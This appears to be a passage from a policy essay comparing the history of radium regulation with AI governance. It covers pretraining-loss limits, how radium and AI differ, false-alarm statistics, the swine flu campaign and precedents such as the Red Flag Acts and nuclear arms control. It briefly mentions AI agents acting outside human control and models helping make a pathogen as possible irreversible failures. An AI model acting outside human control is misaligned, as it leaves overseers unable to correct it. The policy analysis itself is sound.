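Another approach is to make development wait for safety work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and a lower loss usually means a stronger model. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.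 Regulators would then be closer to the position they had with radium, which changed little while they studied it.

Pretraining loss is easier to compare over time than a list of abilities, but it doesn't measure the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. So a developer could stay within the limit and still make its agents much better at paid work.

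## Whether radium is a sound guide to AI

An argument from radium to AI has several steps, and any of them could be wrong:

1. Companies sold radium widely before anyone understood how it harmed people, and AI companies are doing the same.
2. Officials responded slowly and narrowly to radium because the illness took years to appear, the company held much of the evidence, and the law covered other injuries.
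3. The same conditions hold for AI.
4. Nothing else about AI is different enough to change the outcome.
5. Officials will therefore respond slowly and narrowly to AI's harms too.

Like the early radium companies, AI companies sell a product whose harms nobody fully understands. But many AI companies look for dangers before release, which the radium companies did not do.

The claim about causes is harder to establish because a single case cannot show which of several causes mattered. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed within weeks and led to a new drug law within a year, which suggests that the slowness of radium poisoning delayed the response to it. But many of the elixir's victims were children, which may also have hastened the law.

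Radium is a much better guide to slow harms from AI, such as dependence on a chatbot, than to computer break-ins. In cases of dependence, as with radium, the company holds the records, whereas the victim of a break-in has records of its own.

Some uses of a historical comparison require less similarity between the two cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews scholarship that compares AI with nuclear technology, and finds that scholars use the comparison for several purposes that do not depend on the two being alike. Radium can also be useful in this way. The case of the Drinkers' report shows that a company can pay for a safety study and then withhold it, and anyone drafting rules for AI audits can guard against that even if AI has little in common with radium.

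### How radium and AI differ

Radium stayed the same while scientists studied it. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen observes that the physics of radiation is stable, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a small adjustment can change how safe one is. Radium exposure could also be measured, so Robley Evans could rank 27 people by the amount in their bodies and see at what level illness began. Nobody has a comparable unit for AI. Two people who each spend 100 hours with a chatbot may have entirely different conversations, and an update may change the model halfway through. Regulators should therefore be slow to set a permanent numerical limit, but they should require records early because evidence about a withdrawn model is hard to recover.

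Mistakes with software are also easier to correct than mistakes with radium. A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, while nobody could get the radium out of a dial painter's bones. Regulators can wait longer when a mistake is reversible. But a developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, so any check on such a model has to come before its release. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts these models, which can be copied cheaply, with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex facilities.

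Radium injured people one at a time, so officials could have learned from the first few cases in Orange and protected almost everyone else, though they were slow to do so. *Three Lenses* focuses on irreversible AI failures, such as agents acting outside human control or a model helping someone make a new pathogen. If the first serious case is a catastrophe, regulators will have no smaller cases to learn from, which is a strong reason to act sooner. But acting sooner means acting on weaker evidence, so the most expensive measures will be the hardest to justify.

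Radium behaved the same way after the Bureau of Standards published its limit, but people who misuse AI can adapt to a rule. A criminal refused by one model, for example, can try another. A rule against misuse therefore works best if it covers every model of similar ability, including foreign ones. Governments need time to agree on such a rule, but they can start with the developers in their own countries while they negotiate.

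The AI industry is also far larger than the radium industry was. At $100,000 a gram, American output of radium in 1920 was worth about $3.25 million. Closing that industry would have hurt cancer patients and watchmakers, but hardly anyone else. So many people now use AI at work that a badly designed ban would do far more damage, and legislators should therefore be slower to ban AI than radium.

But the size of the AI industry also makes delay more harmful. Bogen cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares AI to asbestos, which was extremely useful, invisible in everyday life and very hard to remove. Once hospitals and banks depend on a model, a government will find it much harder to order its withdrawal. This is a reason to inspect models early, since inspection costs little compared with the industry's value.

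The last difference is that limits on generative AI raise questions of free expression that, as Bogen points out, industrial chemicals do not. A ban on radium water would not have restricted anyone's speech. American courts closely examine rules about words, such as a rule about what a chatbot may tell a suicidal user. The judge in Megan Garcia's case left open how much protection a chatbot's output has.

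Legislators should therefore take more time over rules about content, since a court could strike down a careless one. Illinois judges struck down part of the state's occupational disease law in 1935, though for vagueness rather than on free speech grounds. Concerns about free speech are much less of a reason to delay rules on computer security, or on agents that break into networks, because those rules do not limit what anyone may say or read.

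### How often early alarms are wrong

Whether governments should act on early warnings about AI depends partly on how often such warnings are right. Many people conclude from radium that governments should act, but radium cannot show how often warnings are right, because historians study it for the deaths it caused. If dial painting had been harmless, the Drinkers' report would have been wrong and few people would know about it.

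The same problem affects whole collections of cases. Lambert's history of radiation comes from a 2001 European Environment Agency volume in which every case study was about a warning that officials had failed to act on. *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) cites the agency's 2013 sequel, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in arguing that AI companies are misleading the public. We can learn from such cases how companies behave when their products are dangerous, but not how likely a new product is to be dangerous, because the editors chose most of the cases for the harm involved.

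The editors were aware of this. For the first volume they asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and received no suitable ones. In the sequel, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics had called overregulation. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that it did not exist.

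| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| No government had regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only one of several dangers | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra maize planted in expectation of a blight. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

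Their figures do not support such a firm conclusion. They counted four false alarms in 88 cases, which is less than 5 per cent, but the 88 include 24 cases that they set aside for reasons other than the strength of the evidence. Of the other 64 alarms, four were false, 28 were real and 32 were undecided. The share of false alarms would be 6 per cent if all the undecided risks proved real, and 56 per cent if none did.

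The 28 risks classified as real are also open to dispute. The review builds on an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the earlier study's criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, for example because no safe threshold is known. By that reasoning, a tiny dose of radium would be a proven danger, although scientists still disagree about whether it is harmful.

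The definition also excludes alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, and large studies later found no link. Hansen and Tickner did not count this as a false alarm, because health agencies had recommended the vaccine throughout.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University produced a more useful estimate. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had listed in 1977, before much of the later evidence arrived. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. At that rate, a new warning would have a 58 per cent chance of being right, which is more than enough to justify a cheap precaution like ending lip-pointing, but slightly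 too low to justify closing the plants in the earlier example.

Mazur also found that valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised institution than from officials or campaign groups, and that the amount of publicity did not indicate whether a warning was valid. Radium fits this pattern only partly, because the Drinkers at Harvard were right, but so was the Consumers' League, a campaign group. Warnings about AI come from universities, campaigners and developers, so the source of a warning may be a poor guide to whether it is right.

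Mazur's rate applies best to AI harms that resemble his cases, such as injury to users' health. It cannot settle the argument about human extinction. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, presents that fear as a false alarm, but this would be hard to prove by Hansen and Tickner's standard, because ten more years without a catastrophe could mean that the danger was imaginary, that safeguards had worked, or that models were not yet capable enough.

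Reassurance can also be mistaken. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recalls predictions that steam trains would stop cows from grazing and hens from laying, and suggests that fears about human-like AI were similarly exaggerated because research was not advancing as fast as feared. But by November 2026, an AI agent could match professionals on two in five freelance projects.

The swine flu campaign shows how much harm a false alarm can do. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain resembling the one from 1918, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the campaign after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The nerve disease was more common among vaccinated people. The flu epidemic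 never came, and the government later paid $83 million in compensation.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. Production would have cost the same, but nobody would have suffered side effects. The committee hardly discussed the idea, partly because distributing the vaccine during an outbreak might have taken too long. Governments could prepare for AI similarly by drafting emergency restrictions and training inspectors before deciding whether to use them. The same objection would apply if a dangerous model could spread faster than officials could act.

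### Why radium disappeared

Radium's decline can make regulation look more effective than it was, because other materials also replaced radium. After the Second World War, hospitals increasingly treated tumours with radioactive cobalt and caesium from reactors, and manufacturers of luminous dials switched to tritium and promethium. Tritium's beta particles are too weak to get through skin, and most tritium swallowed in water leaves the body within weeks, while some swallowed radium stays in the bones for decades.

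The timing suggests that these substitutes mattered more than rules. Wartime demand kept thousands of people working with radium paint after the 1941 limit, and manufacturers used it until the 1960s. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered isotopes from reactors but not radium, so the replacements were under tighter federal control, and a buyer who mainly wanted to avoid regulation would have stayed with radium.

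Rules and lawsuits probably still helped by giving manufacturers a reason to seek safer paint. Radium tonics didn't work, so nobody needed a substitute when they disappeared.

AI developers replace their products much more often than watchmakers changed their paint, but usually with more capable models, which may be more dangerous. Substitution can still help with particular tasks. A company that only needs to sort invoices can use a small model that would be little use for breaking into a network. Hansen and Tickner found that the mistakes over saccharin and irradiated food did less damage because alternatives were available. Where a safer system can do the same job, regulators can restrict the riskier one on weaker evidence, because an unnecessary restriction would do less harm.

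### Other precedents

Bogen thinks anyone who picks an analogy for AI is also taking a side on who should control it. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to want arms control and a small group of cleared experts in charge, while people who compare it with electricity want investment and fewer restrictions.

| Precedent | When governments acted | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | 1970s and 1980s, after decades of exposure | Measure independently, and look for harm that builds up slowly |
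| Nuclear arms control | International agency founded in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima | Create an international body with inspectors |
| Meat inspection | 1906, after a novel exposed conditions in the plants | Inspect before sale, and limit industry's influence on inspectors |
| Red Flag Acts | 1865, about 20 years before the first petrol cars | Avoid rigid rules for a technology that is still changing |
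| Nanotechnology | From the 2000s, before any known mass injury | Label and test new products while evidence is still arriving |

Chemicals are the closest parallel to radium. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals", seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and Bogen writes that the company suppressed the evidence. Even with independent measurements, federal agencies drew very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. AI regulators should expect similar disputes even if they gain full access to models. Bogen also suggests learning from laws that presume an exposure caused an illness. Such a presumption could have helped dial painters with cancers that also occur in people who were never exposed to radium.

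OpenAI head Sam Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent in Senate testimony in May 2023. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, warns against simple versions of this analogy. Governments held most of the dangerous nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas companies lead in AI. The nuclear system also adopted the safeguards that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable. Arms control and radium both involved a physical material that inspectors could measure, but a copied AI model does not.

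Secrecy is another weakness of the nuclear model. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission from 1939. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers and took their absence as confirmation that a weapon was possible. AI companies that suddenly stop publishing on a dangerous subject could reveal the same kind of information.

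The article also describes a case in which, unlike with radium, regulation began before anyone had been hurt. In the mid-1970s, biologists called for a pause in research that combined DNA from different organisms, and federal guidelines followed in June 1976. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, debated the research publicly for months and adopted stricter rules in February 1977. It then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Early rules therefore need not drive an industry away, at least when researchers help to write them and can still do their work.

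People who warn against regulating early usually cite the Red Flag Acts. The 1865 Act required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of a vehicle, and set a speed limit of two miles an hour in towns. Parliament had steam engines weighing up to 14 tons in mind, but the rules also applied to the one-ton cars that came later. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Keith Lindsey reports the common view that Britain lost its lead in car-making because of the Acts, though he does not try to prove it. Petrol cars appeared in the mid-1880s and Parliament relaxed the rules in 1896, so the Acts could have held those cars back for about ten years at most.

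Parliament and New Jersey both wrote laws around the version of the problem they had already seen, though Parliament restricted too much and New Jersey compensated too little. Interested businesses also shaped the rules in several of these cases. Carriage operators and railways lobbied for the 1865 Act. The largest American meatpackers supported federal inspection once taxpayers were going to pay for it, and the new requirements burdened their smaller competitors. The radium industry had a seat on the committee that set the 1941 limit. Leading AI developers may be sincere when they call for regulation, but legislators should check which competitors the rules would hurt.

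Nanotechnology, which uses particles less than about 100 nanometres across, is the case least affected by hindsight, because the European Environment Agency included it in the 2013 volume while its effects were still uncertain. The European Union had already decided that cosmetics labels must identify such particles. No mass injury has followed, but that does not show whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary.

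The histories of chemicals, meatpacking and radium all support giving governments inspectors who do not rely on what producers tell them. These cases are weaker evidence than three separate cases would normally be, because people remember all three for failures of oversight. The low cost of inspecting AI early is a stronger argument for doing it.
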